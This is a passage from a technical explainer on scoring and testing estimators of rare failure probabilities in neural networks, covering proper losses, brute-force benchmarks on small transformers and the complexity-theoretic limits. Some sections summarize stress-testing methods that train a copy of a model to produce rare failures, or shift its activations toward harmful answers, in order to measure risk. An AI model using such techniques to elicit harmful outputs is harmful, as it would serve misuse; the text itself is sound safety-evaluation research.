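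Every loss of this kind is proper. Its derivative with respect to p̂ is (p̂ − p) · w(p̂). An estimator who is unsure of p averages this over the possible values of p, which gives (p̂ − E[p]) · w(p̂). The average is negative when p̂ is below E[p] and positive when it is above, so the expected loss is lowest at p̂ = E[p]. Statisticians call these Bregman losses. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) identifies them as the losses for which the mean is the best report. For absolute error, the best report is the median.

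Now suppose we also want the loss to depend only on the ratio p/p̂, so that a tenfold error costs the same at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. If p and p̂ both become ten times smaller, every distance t − p becomes ten times smaller, and so does the length of the slide. The total would fall a hundredfold unless the price rose a hundredfold. The price therefore has to be proportional to 1/t², and the integral becomes

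p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

This is the Itakura–Saito loss. Apart from a constant factor, it is the only smooth loss that meets both requirements. Wu and Hilton chose it for the same two reasons: it is proper, and it is sensitive to errors about tiny probabilities. Economists regularly use the same loss, under the name QLIKE, to evaluate forecasts of variance (*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, 2026).

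If the estimate is ten times too low, p/p̂ is 10, and the loss is 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. If it is ten times too high, the loss is 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. This gap widens quickly with the size of the error. For a factor of two, the loss is 0.31 if the estimate is too low and 0.19 if it is too high. For a factor of a thousand, the losses are about 992 and 5.9.

The asymmetry follows from requiring that the loss be proper and depend only on the ratio, not from a judgment that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

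The loss also accounts for both of the faults described above. Let m be the average p among the cases that receive a particular estimate p̂. Their average loss is the sum of two parts,

[m/p̂ − ln(m/p̂) − 1] + [ln m − average of ln p].

The first part is zero if the estimator is calibrated. The second is zero only if all the cases with that estimate have the same p, so it measures the failure to separate them. For the best constant estimate, the first part is zero and the whole loss comes from the second. In Wu and Hilton's tests, the best constant had an average loss of 2.5 to 2.6, depending on the model. That is roughly the loss expected if the ordinary average of p were 12 to 14 times its geometric average (the number whose logarithm is the average of the logarithms). A method has to have a lower average loss than the best constant to show that its estimates contain information about individual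 targets.

### Why the mean can be far from every true value

Suppose that an estimator has done all it can with a model and is left with two possibilities. There is a 90% chance that p is 10⁻⁹ and a 10% chance that it is 10⁻⁴. The mean is

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

so that is the proper report. It is ten thousand times too high in nine cases out of ten, and ten times too low in the tenth. It is never close.

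Averaging the logarithms, a natural choice when probabilities differ by orders of magnitude, gives an expected Itakura–Saito loss of about 3,160, compared with about 8 for the mean probability. The average exponent is 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × (−4) = −8.5, so the estimate is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. This is within a factor of about three of the truth 90% of the time, but in the remaining cases it is too low by a factor of more than thirty thousand.

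One might still want the mean because it gives the right total number of failures across many models. If a thousand such models each answer a million queries, the nine hundred safer ones will produce about one failure between them, and the hundred dangerous ones about ten thousand. Multiplying the billion queries by the mean probability, 10⁻⁵, gives that total, whereas multiplying them by the probability obtained from averaging the logarithms gives about three.

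Wu and Hilton also report a second score, the squared difference between ln p and ln p̂, which they note isn't proper. The best estimate under this score is the probability-weighted geometric mean of the possible values of p, here 3 × 10⁻⁹. A developer might reasonably prefer this score for estimating the typical order of magnitude, but it is unsuitable for estimating how many failures to expect, since nearly all of them come from the unlikely case.

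The same reasoning applies to estimates that rest on an assumption. The twenty features in the Alignment Research Center's illustration had a joint probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ if they were independent, and 10⁻⁶ if a rare condition could switch them all on. An analyst who thinks there is even a 1% chance that such a condition exists should report about 10⁻⁸, but a formula that assumes independence still returns 10⁻⁴⁰. For very small estimates, the right number to report can depend almost entirely on how likely the method's assumptions are to be wrong.

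A small test of an estimator can be misleading. If a tester checks five models from the population above, there is a 59% chance that none of them is dangerous, and then the proper report of 10⁻⁵ looks ten thousand times too high on all five. Choosing test cases by their true values can also mislead. Wu and Hilton test only tokens for which p lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, because rarer ones are too hard to measure and more common ones are too easy to estimate. Applied to our population, that rule would discard every dangerous model and make the proper report look badly wrong. An estimator that knows the rule can allow for it, but its reports are then proper only for the cases the rule keeps.

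An estimator could report both possibilities with their probabilities instead of a single number. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes proper scoring rules as an extension of Bregman losses to entire probability distributions, so a tester could score such a report. However, the methods researchers have tested on rare tokens return a single p̂.

### Estimates of zero, and corrections fitted to known answers

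The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite if p̂ is zero and p isn't. This is fair in principle, since the estimate is off by an infinite factor. But importance sampling often returns zero, and a single zero would make a method's average loss infinite, however good its other estimates were.

Wu and Hilton deal with this by adjusting the estimates before they score them. They replace each estimate x by

ax^c + b,

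and choose a, b and c to make the Itakura–Saito loss as low as possible, separately for each method and input distribution. The constant b replaces the zeros with a small positive number. The other two constants shift and stretch the estimates on a logarithmic scale. To keep the curve from fitting the peculiarities of particular tokens, they score each token with constants that they fitted to the others.

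A score computed after this adjustment is fitted measures how much information the estimates contain, not whether the raw estimates are calibrated. Suppose a method always returns exactly one hundredth of p. With a = 100, c = 1 and b = 0, it gets a perfect score, even though its raw estimates understate every risk a hundredfold.

That choice is defensible for comparing methods in an experiment. But as Parulekar and Liu point out, the adjustment isn't available in deployment. Fitting the curve requires the true probabilities of rare failures, and a developer who had those wouldn't need the estimator.

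A developer could try fitting the curve to more common failures and then applying it to rare ones. Both teams do something similar when they tune their methods, choosing settings on tokens with p between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, a range that ordinary sampling can measure. A correction carries over only if the method makes the same kind of error on rare failures as on common ones. Parulekar and Liu found that Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimates most on the rarest tokens, so a curve fitted to common tokens would probably correct those estimates too little.

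Dawid cites a 1958 suggestion that listeners correct forecasts in this way, treating "30%" as 20% if it rains on only 20% of the days when a forecaster says 30%. He warns that such a correction can make the forecasts calibrated overall but still leave them wrong on some subsets of days.

### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu's alternative leaves the estimates alone and changes the price. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss uses w(t) = (t + ε)^(−α), so that

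B(p, p̂) = ∫ (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t again running from p to p̂.

The small constant ε > 0 keeps the price finite at t = 0, and therefore keeps the loss finite at p̂ = 0. The exponent α > 0 sets how steeply the price rises towards zero. If we write P for p + ε and P̂ for p̂ + ε, the integral works out, for any α other than 1 or 2, as

B = [P̂^(2−α) − P^(2−α)]/(2 − α) − P · [P̂^(1−α) − P^(1−α)]/(1 − α).

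At α = 2 it is P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1, which is the Itakura–Saito loss after adding ε to both numbers.

At α = 2, Parulekar and Liu set ε to 3.3 × 10⁻¹³. The loss for an estimate of zero is then about 3,000 if p is 10⁻⁹, and about 30 million if p is 10⁻⁵. Both losses are roughly p/ε, so they are finite but depend on the tester's choice of ε. One estimate of zero on a fairly common token can outweigh every other error in a test. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude and report that the ranking of methods stayed stable. If p is far below ε, such as 10⁻¹⁵, the loss for an estimate of zero is close to zero, so the tester has to choose ε well below the smallest true probability in the test.

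For a given ratio of p̂ to p, the loss without the shift is proportional to p^(2−α). To make tokens of different rarity comparable, Parulekar and Liu multiply each token's loss by p^(α−2−γ) before averaging. With γ = 0, the powers of p cancel and the weighted loss depends only on the ratio, apart from a small distortion due to ε. With γ above zero, a token that is ten times rarer gets 10^γ times the weight.

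The cost of a tenfold error then depends on α as follows, with γ = 0 and ε small enough to ignore.

| α | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error, rescaled) | 0.405 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.405 |

At α = 1.5, the penalty is the same for overestimates and underestimates that are off by the same factor. At higher values of α, underestimates get the larger penalty, and the imbalance grows with the size of the error. At α = 2, the penalty for an underestimate is 1.6 times that for an overestimate when both are off by a factor of two, 4.8 times when they are off by a factor of ten, and 26 times when they are off by a factor of a hundred. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods, about 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6, with γ between 1 and 2, for an audit of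 catastrophic risks in which false alarms are tolerable. The choice can change which method scores best, as it did in their tests.

The weights raise a difficulty, however. Parulekar and Liu argue that they give an estimator no reason to misreport, because they don't depend on p̂. That is right if the estimator knows p, since the loss is then lowest at p̂ = p whatever the weight. An estimator that is unsure of p faces a different calculation, because the weight depends on the unknown p. If k(p) is the weight, the best report is

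E[k(p) · p] / E[k(p)],

which equals the mean of p only in special cases, such as when the weight is constant. Take the model whose p is either 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁴. At α = 1.5 and γ = 0, the weight is 1/√p, which counts the safe case far more heavily than the dangerous one. The best report is then about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 280 times lower than the mean.

The weights are constant only if γ = α − 2. When γ = 0, α must be 2, which gives the Itakura–Saito loss with its small shift. This agrees with the derivation above, in which no other loss was both proper and dependent only on the ratio. Testers can use a score that penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but the best report under such a score will generally not be the expected failure rate.

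Gneiting and Raftery describe a similar problem in weather forecasting. Forecasters often convert a score into a skill score, which is the improvement over a reference forecast divided by the greatest possible improvement. This makes results from different places and seasons easier to compare, but skill scores are generally improper even if the original score was proper.

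## Tests against brute-force sampling

A tester can check an estimator on failures that are rare but still measurable. The estimator gets a small computing budget, and the tester compares its estimate with a measurement of p from naive sampling on a far larger budget. In the tests below, the model under study is fixed, and nobody has trained it to lower the estimate.

### Rare tokens in small language models

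Wu and Hilton used three small transformers (the kind of network behind modern language models) with one, two and four layers. A failure is an input on which the model outputs a chosen target token. To measure the probability of failure, p, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs from each input distribution. They then picked up to 256 targets per setting with p between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimator about 65,000 (2¹⁶) runs. Even the most common target would appear less than once on average in that many runs, so naive sampling would usually return zero.

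The tests used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, English words, Spanish text, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. The tokens in each input were drawn independently, so an English input was a jumble of words rather than a sentence. The researchers developed the methods on four distributions and ran only the final versions on the other four, to avoid fitting the methods to the test. The results were similar on both sets of four.

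The table gives the typical factor by which each method missed p. The factors come from Wu and Hilton's average squared errors in ln p, after they used known answers to fit a correction to each method's estimates. The best constant represents naive sampling.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
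| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The methods rank in the same order by average Itakura–Saito loss. On the four-layer model, the loss ranges from 2.62 for the constant to 1.48 for Metropolis–Hastings. Both importance sampling methods beat both activation methods, and the bell-curve method is barely better than the constant. The simpler importance sampling method gets worse as the models get larger. Wu and Hilton think this is because it treats the effects of tokens as additive, and larger models depend more on how tokens interact.

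These averages hide large differences between input distributions. On the four-layer model, with a prompt that gives a word for each letter of a phrase, Metropolis–Hastings had a loss of only 0.55, while the simpler method had 2.30, not much better than the constant's 2.50. On Spanish text the simpler method did better, with 1.66 against 2.19. Quadratic Logit Decomposition barely beat the constant on hexadecimal strings (2.43 against 2.48). A tester with a new input distribution couldn't tell from the averages which method to use.

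Wu and Hilton say that many methods often returned zero, but they don't report how often. When they gave Quadratic Logit Decomposition many more samples than its budget allowed, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still worse than importance sampling. So more samples don't fix its main problem, which is the assumption that the two parts of each activation are independent.

The comparison with naive sampling also depends on how many failures the tester cares about. Importance sampling needs a new search for each target, whereas one set of ordinary runs can be used for all of them. A budget of 65,536 runs for each of 256 targets adds up to almost 17 million runs. In that many ordinary runs, a one-in-a-million token would appear about 17 times. The per-target budget is the right one for a developer who has a single failure detector and wants to estimate a single probability.

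### The same test without a correction

Parulekar and Liu used the same models, input distributions and measured probabilities, but scored the estimates without adjusting them. They added their own method, which runs adaptive multilevel splitting on activations, and fixed a bug in the public code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition that had made that method look worse than it was. The table shows average Shifted-Power Bregman losses for the two activation methods at α = 1.5, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, and at α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more.

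| Model | Quadratic Logit Decomposition, α = 1.5 | Activation splitting, α = 1.5 | Quadratic Logit Decomposition, α = 2 | Activation splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Two layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | about 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, splitting is clearly better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the models and slightly better on the third. When underestimates are penalized more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition does best on all three, because its errors are mostly overestimates. The importance sampling methods, which did best in Wu and Hilton's test, are now far behind, mainly because they frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens. Their average losses are between 225 and 707 at α = 1.5, and between about 84,000 and 540,000 at α = 2.

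None of these scores is good in absolute terms. Every p lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so a tester who ignored the models and guessed 10⁻⁷ for every target would never be off by more than a factor of 100, and the loss at α = 1.5 would never exceed 16.2. Every method's average was higher than that. At α = 2, where the loss is almost the same as Itakura–Saito, Wu and Hilton's best constant scored about 2.5, and the lowest average here is 7.9. A developer couldn't make such a guess about an unknown risk, because it relies on knowing the range in advance. A few very bad estimates can also dominate an average. Still, the raw estimates were badly calibrated on this test, although Wu and Hilton had found that they contain information about p.

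Repeating an estimate doesn't reveal this kind of error, so close agreement between runs is not evidence that p̂ is near p. Parulekar and Liu ran both activation methods five times on each of 264 targets. In every setting, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error. If a method's estimate for a token is a thousand times too low, its next estimate will usually be about a thousand times too low as well.

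Some of the worst underestimates came from the distribution that the splitting method fits to the activations. Parulekar and Liu varied how heavy its tails were and counted how many of 12 hexadecimal targets got an estimate at least a thousand times too low. The count was 11 with a Gaussian, 1 with their default of moderately heavy tails, and 0 with still heavier tails. The choice made little difference on two other input distributions.

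The measured rates are uncertain for the rarest tokens. If p is 10⁻⁹, 2³² runs produce about four failures on average, and the measured rate has a standard error of 48%. At 10⁻⁸ the standard error is 15%. The measured rates at the bottom of the range are also probably a little too high, because a token enters the test only if its measured rate is above 10⁻⁹, and some tokens pass that threshold by turning up more often than their true probability predicts.

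Parulekar and Liu therefore grouped the targets by how many times each had appeared in the brute-force run. At α = 1.5, splitting did better in every group with fewer than 2,000 appearances per target (p below about 5 × 10⁻⁷). On more common targets, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better on the two larger models, with a loss of 14.9 against 89.2 for splitting on the two-layer model and 9.9 against 30.7 on the four-layer one. The ranking depends on how rare the failure is as well as on how heavily underestimates are penalized.

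Splitting is also slow, taking 300 to 400 times as long per target as Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Running it on all 256 targets for one model and input distribution takes roughly half as much computation as the 4.3 billion runs that measured the true probabilities, according to Parulekar and Liu's counts of arithmetic operations. For a single target, it still takes far less computation than brute force.

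### Random networks

Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center tested cumulant propagation on networks with random weights, the kind their theorem covers. For rare events, they used networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, and made the last hidden layer a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3. The average output is then the probability of crossing the threshold. They grouped the results of 205 random draws by this probability, with each group covering a factor of ten.

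Cumulant propagation tracked cumulants up to third order and used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. Naive sampling with that many runs reaches its limit at a probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities a hundred times lower, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30%. It was more accurate than every alternative down to probabilities of around 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit. Below that, no method was much better than estimating zero.

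The alternatives help show where the accuracy comes from. One was to run samples, measure the mean and variance of the threshold's input, and read the probability from a Gaussian. Measuring the third cumulant from the samples as well worked better, and calculating it from the weights instead worked better still for the same amount of computation.

Relative error penalizes underestimates only lightly, though. An estimate of zero has a relative error of 100% however large p is, and an estimate a hundred times too low has one of 99%. A relative error under 30% is still a strong result if it holds for each network, but Wu and colleagues report it as a root-mean-square figure for each group, so a few networks in a group could be much further off.

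The method gets worse as networks get deeper or narrower. Wu and colleagues measured this on a related task, estimating the average output of random networks without the threshold. With 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the squared error of the best versions was around 1,000 times smaller than that of naive sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers it was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Estimates were poor for narrow networks, especially deep ones, and tracking more cumulants could make them worse.

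These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, cumulant propagation still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but its advantage was generally smaller. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage mostly to inefficient code for a small part of the calculation. All these results are for untrained networks.

### Larger language models and random outputs

A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so it can fail on a prompt that it normally handles well. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of such a failure for a fixed prompt. They train a copy of the model to produce the failure often, then use the copy's outputs for importance sampling.

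The method penalizes the copy for moving too far from the original, which keeps it from concentrating on a few easy ways of producing the event. It adjusts the penalty according to how unevenly the importance weights are spread. The method can start without examples of the event, but it needs a smooth score that rises as the output gets closer to the event. Such a score may be hard to find for a vaguely defined harm.

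Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 10⁻⁹, and compared its results with separately estimated reference probabilities. They used GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ in the family that was easiest to verify, even counting the compute used to train the copy. If that factor held evenly, a measurement that needed ten billion ordinary runs would take only as much compute as about twelve million of them.

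They score the estimates by their 95th-percentile error, which is the error that 95% of repeated attempts stay within, measured in orders of magnitude. They argue that average squared error can look too good because a limited number of repeats may miss the rare attempts that go badly wrong. For events with probability below 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, 128 samples from the trained copy gave a 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to tell 10⁻⁹ from 10⁻⁶ but not from 10⁻⁸.

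They also tried a method by Dorman and colleagues that searches for rare outputs by changing a text in small random steps. It found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Such a search can get stuck when the failing outputs are isolated from one another.

Angell and colleagues studied harmful outputs, which are closer to what developers worry about. They shifted the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the samples to correct for the shift. For harmful outputs with a probability of around 10⁻⁴, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling. Yang and colleagues point out that this method needs examples of the harmful output to build the altered model, and these may be hard to get if the output is very rare. At 10⁻⁴ they are easy to get, since a million ordinary runs would produce about a hundred.

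Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across many queries instead of an estimate for one. They extrapolated the tail of the risk scores observed in a small set of queries and compared the forecasts with results from sets up to a thousand times as large. They report that they could predict when several kinds of bad behaviour would appear, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis. A thousandfold extrapolation is useful for a product launch, where the number of queries grows quickly, but estimating a failure probability of 10⁻¹² from a feasible test requires a much larger one.

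In earlier work, Phuong and colleagues (2024) proposed two shortcuts for estimating how often an AI agent completes a difficult task that it almost always fails. The first divides the task into stages and combines the agent's success rates on them. The second has a human expert choose among the agent's attempts at each step, then corrects for the help. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) found that both gave less noisy estimates than naive sampling, but that the estimates were biased. The first shortcut underestimated the true success rate on many tasks, and the second underestimated it by more, on all of them. Such underestimates are unsafe when the task is dangerous, because they make the agent seem less capable than it is.

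### Failures too rare for brute force

A brute-force test can show how accurate an estimator is on models like those tested, at failure rates high enough to measure by sampling. It gives no direct evidence about rarer failures, and there are specific reasons to doubt that the results apply to them.

The errors grow as targets get rarer, even within the range that Parulekar and Liu could measure. On the one-layer model, the loss of Quadratic Logit Decomposition at α = 1.5 was 14.4 for the most common group of targets and 138.6 for the rarest. An estimator would get the first score if it were always off by a factor of about 80, and the second if it were always off by a factor of about 5,000. The two groups differ in p by only two or three orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether the errors keep growing at that pace for even rarer targets.

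The choice of targets also favours methods that search for failing inputs. Every target in the token tests appeared at least five times in 4.3 billion random inputs, so there was always a failing input to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string, where search would fail. Importance sampling would return zero for any particular string, but treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. The activation methods, or something like them, might do better on failures like this, but a brute-force test can't include such failures.

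For the same reason, the token tests leave out failures that can't happen. An estimator that returned 10⁻⁷ for a token the model never outputs would not be penalized, since the tests include no such tokens. But a developer choosing between a safe model and a dangerous one needs the estimate for the safe model to be low, and it might not be if the estimator overestimates as much as Quadratic Logit Decomposition does on rare tokens.

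Larger tests would extend the range only slowly. To see a hundred failures at p = 10⁻¹², a tester needs 10¹⁴ runs, over 20,000 times as many as Wu and Hilton used for each model and input distribution. A service that answers a billion queries a day would take more than 270 years to process that many.

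## Judging an estimate whose true value cannot be measured

When a failure is too rare to appear in any feasible number of runs, nobody can compare the estimate p̂ with the true probability p. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, makes it very unlikely that any method fast enough to use could be proved accurate on every network. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker standards, such as whether estimates are right on average over a class of similar problems, or whether they are consistent with other estimates from the same method.

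### No efficient method is accurate on every network

The usual example is a kind of logical formula called 3-SAT. It contains variables that can each be true or false, grouped into clauses of three:

(x₁ or not-x₃ or x₄) and (not-x₂ or x₃ or not-x₅) and (x₂ or not-x₄ or x₅).

An assignment sets every variable to true or false, and it satisfies the formula if it makes at least one entry in each clause true. If a model reads an assignment and fails exactly when that assignment satisfies the formula, and all assignments are equally likely, then p is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula.

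This formula is small enough to calculate p by hand. Each clause rules out four of the 32 assignments, because only one combination of its three variables makes all its entries false, and the other two variables can take any values. No assignment breaks two clauses, because any two of these clauses contain some variable with opposite signs. The clauses therefore rule out 12 assignments and leave 20, so p is 20/32, or 0.625.

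With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments. Deciding whether any of them satisfies the formula is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Estimating p accurately is at least as hard. An estimate that is always within a fixed factor of p, such as a thousand, must be zero when p is zero and above zero otherwise, so it would show whether the formula has a solution. Neural networks can compute formulas like these, so a fast method that was accurate on every network would also solve 3-SAT.

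*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that exactly counting the inputs on which a network violates a safety property is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula. The paper gives an exact method and a randomized one that needs much less computation and returns an approximate count with a probabilistic bound.

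Ten thousand random runs will usually estimate p to within one percentage point, whatever the network does. The hard part is getting the order of magnitude right when p is tiny. The result also concerns only the worst case. It shows that p is hard to estimate for some networks, but not that these include the networks developers actually train.

### Being right on average over a reference class

The simplest estimate for a 3-SAT formula treats its clauses as independent. A clause with three different variables is true for seven of the eight combinations of their values, so the estimate for three clauses is (7/8)³, or about 0.67. That is a little too high here because no assignment violates more than one clause.

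But the same estimate is exactly right on average over a family of similar formulas. If we keep the variables where they are in the formula and flip a coin for each of the nine entries to decide whether it has a "not", there are 512 possible formulas. Neyman (2024) uses this family to study such estimates in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. Each clause has a 1/8 chance of ruling out any given assignment, independently of the other clauses because each has its own coin flips. The assignment therefore survives all three clauses with probability exactly (7/8)³. Since this is true of every assignment, the average of p over the 512 formulas is also (7/8)³.

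The estimate is calibrated over its reference class, the 512 formulas. Wu and colleagues' theorem also holds over a reference class, the class of random networks.

An analyst can improve on the independence estimate by using more information about the formula. One refinement accounts for how many variables are true. If most entries have no "not", assignments with many true variables tend to make all the clauses true together, which the independence estimate misses. For each possible number m of true variables, the analyst works out each clause's chance of being true when exactly m of the n variables are true, then multiplies these chances. The final estimate is the average of these products, each weighted by the share of assignments that have m true variables.

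A second refinement looks at one variable at a time. Suppose xᵢ appears without "not" in a of the formula's k clauses and with "not" in b of them. When xᵢ is true, it makes the first a clauses true by itself, and each of the other b has to rely on its two remaining entries, which succeed three times in four if their signs are random. When xᵢ is false, the roles swap. Over all the formulas that have the same signs for xᵢ, the average of p is

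vᵢ = ½ · [(3/4)^a + (3/4)^b] · (7/8)^(k−a−b).

A single lopsided variable can matter a lot. If xᵢ appears in 20 clauses and never with a "not", vᵢ is more than seven times the independence estimate.

The analyst then has to combine the estimates for each variable. Linear regression finds the combination with the lowest mean squared error over the reference class. Because the signs of different variables are independent in this class, that combination is (7/8)^k plus each variable's adjustment, vᵢ − (7/8)^k. In our formula, x₁ appears only once, so its adjustment is zero. Each of the other four variables appears once with "not" and once without, which lowers the estimate by 7/512 per variable. The result is 315/512, or 0.615.

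The table compares the estimates on three formulas small enough to count.

| Formula (five variables) | True p | Independence | Number of true variables | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three clauses above | 0.625 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| The same clauses without any "not" | 0.719 | 0.670 | 0.762 | 0.725 |
| All ten possible clauses without any "not" | 0.500 | 0.263 | 0.610 | 0.674 |

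Regression is very close on the first two formulas but is the least accurate of the refinements on the third, where every variable is lopsided. A method with the lowest average error over a class can still make large errors on some of its members.

Regression can also give impossible answers. In a formula with 40 clauses, where 60 variables each appear once with "not" and once without, each variable lowers the estimate by 1/49 of the estimate's starting value. The 60 adjustments add up to more than the starting value, so the estimated share of satisfying assignments is about −0.001. Replacing negative estimates with zero would make the estimates too high on average over the class.

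Another difficulty is that every formula belongs to many reference classes. The average p is 0.670 over all 512 sign patterns and 0.656 over those that share our formula's signs for x₂. The narrowest class contains only our formula, so its average is the true p, 0.625. Each figure is exactly right on average over its own class, so an analyst who claims to be right on average has to name the class and explain why the case at hand belongs to it. For example, a formula chosen because many assignments satisfy it doesn't belong in a class of random formulas.

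### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) began the attempt to find a standard that doesn't depend on a reference class. It starts from a habit of mathematicians, who multiply the chances of A and B to estimate the chance of both when they know of no connection between them, and revise the estimate if they later notice one. The paper also introduced cumulant propagation, for circuits that add and multiply numbers.

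Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if the primality of x and x + 2 were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. But when x is a prime above two, x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, this and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The corrected estimate appears to agree with experimental data, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

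In the paper, ARC asks whether a program could do this kind of reasoning. The program, called a heuristic estimator, would take a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. It wouldn't look for arguments itself. ARC compares it to a proof checker, which only checks the proofs it receives.

When we can't measure the true values, we can't require estimates to be accurate, but we can require them to be consistent. Among other things, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, repeating an argument should not change an estimate, and an estimate should not be negative if the quantity has been proved to be at least zero. These conditions exclude some natural methods, such as always choosing the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything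 more about them. The midpoint method gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of one half. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the combinations must occur.

Our regression estimate also fails, because it can be negative even though the share of satisfying assignments provably never is. Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator that met all their conditions, and their own best attempt often returned probabilities below zero or above one.

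### An estimator should not be able to predict its own errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that if an estimator can predict that its estimate is probably too low, it should already have raised it.

One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the best guess for the sum of all twenty is 90. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The sixth decimal digit of √102 is 4, which lowers it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. The first estimate was too high, but nothing known at that point indicated this.

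The paper states the requirement in three ways. Write G(p | Π) for the estimate of p that an estimator G returns when it has taken in the set of arguments Π. (Here p can be any quantity with a definite value, including a failure probability.) The first condition is iterated estimation:

G( G(p | Π) | Π′ ) = G(p | Π′), where Π′ is a part of Π.

The left side is G's estimate of what it would return given all of Π, based on only the few arguments in Π′. This estimate should equal G's current estimate. For example, after the first digit, G's estimate of its next estimate should be 90.5.

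Error orthogonality extends this to G's estimates of other quantities:

G( (p − G(p | Π)) · G(q | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0, where q is any quantity and Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π.

G's own estimate of the correlation between its error on p and its estimate of q should be zero. Otherwise, G could use its estimate of q to improve its estimate of p. For example, suppose G also estimates how often two features inside a model are active together, and can calculate that its failure estimates tend to be too low when this figure is high. It could then improve its failure estimates by adding some multiple of the figure.

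A weakness of both conditions is that they concern G's estimates of its own output. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that recognizes when G is estimating itself and returns the required answer, without improving G's reasoning about anything else. The conditions also give little help in designing G, because even the simplest case involves G's own code.

The third condition, accuracy, avoids this by replacing the outer G with an average over a population of problems:

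E[(p − p̂) · X] = 0,

where X is any number that one can compute for each problem. If X is always 1, this means that the estimates are right on average. If X is p̂ itself, it means that multiplying all the estimates by a constant wouldn't reduce their mean squared error. For the 512 formulas, the independence estimate passes both of these tests. It fails when X is v₂, the estimate based on the signs of x₂, because p tends to be higher where v₂ is higher. The regression estimate passes that test too.

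However, accuracy can be very hard to achieve even on simple problems. One of the paper's test cases is the average product of several correlated Gaussian quantities. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways of dividing the quantities into pairs, and twenty quantities have more than 650 million such pairings. Suppose two arguments each add up the terms for some of these pairings. Combining them by regression requires knowing how many pairings they share. The paper proves that counting the shared pairings is #P-hard by constructing two sets whose overlap is equal in size to the number of satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula.

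The proof covers only combinations that add multiples of the two partial sums, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other fast method would be exactly accurate either. An approximate method estimates the overlap by sampling, though its running time can grow exponentially when the two sets are nearly the same.

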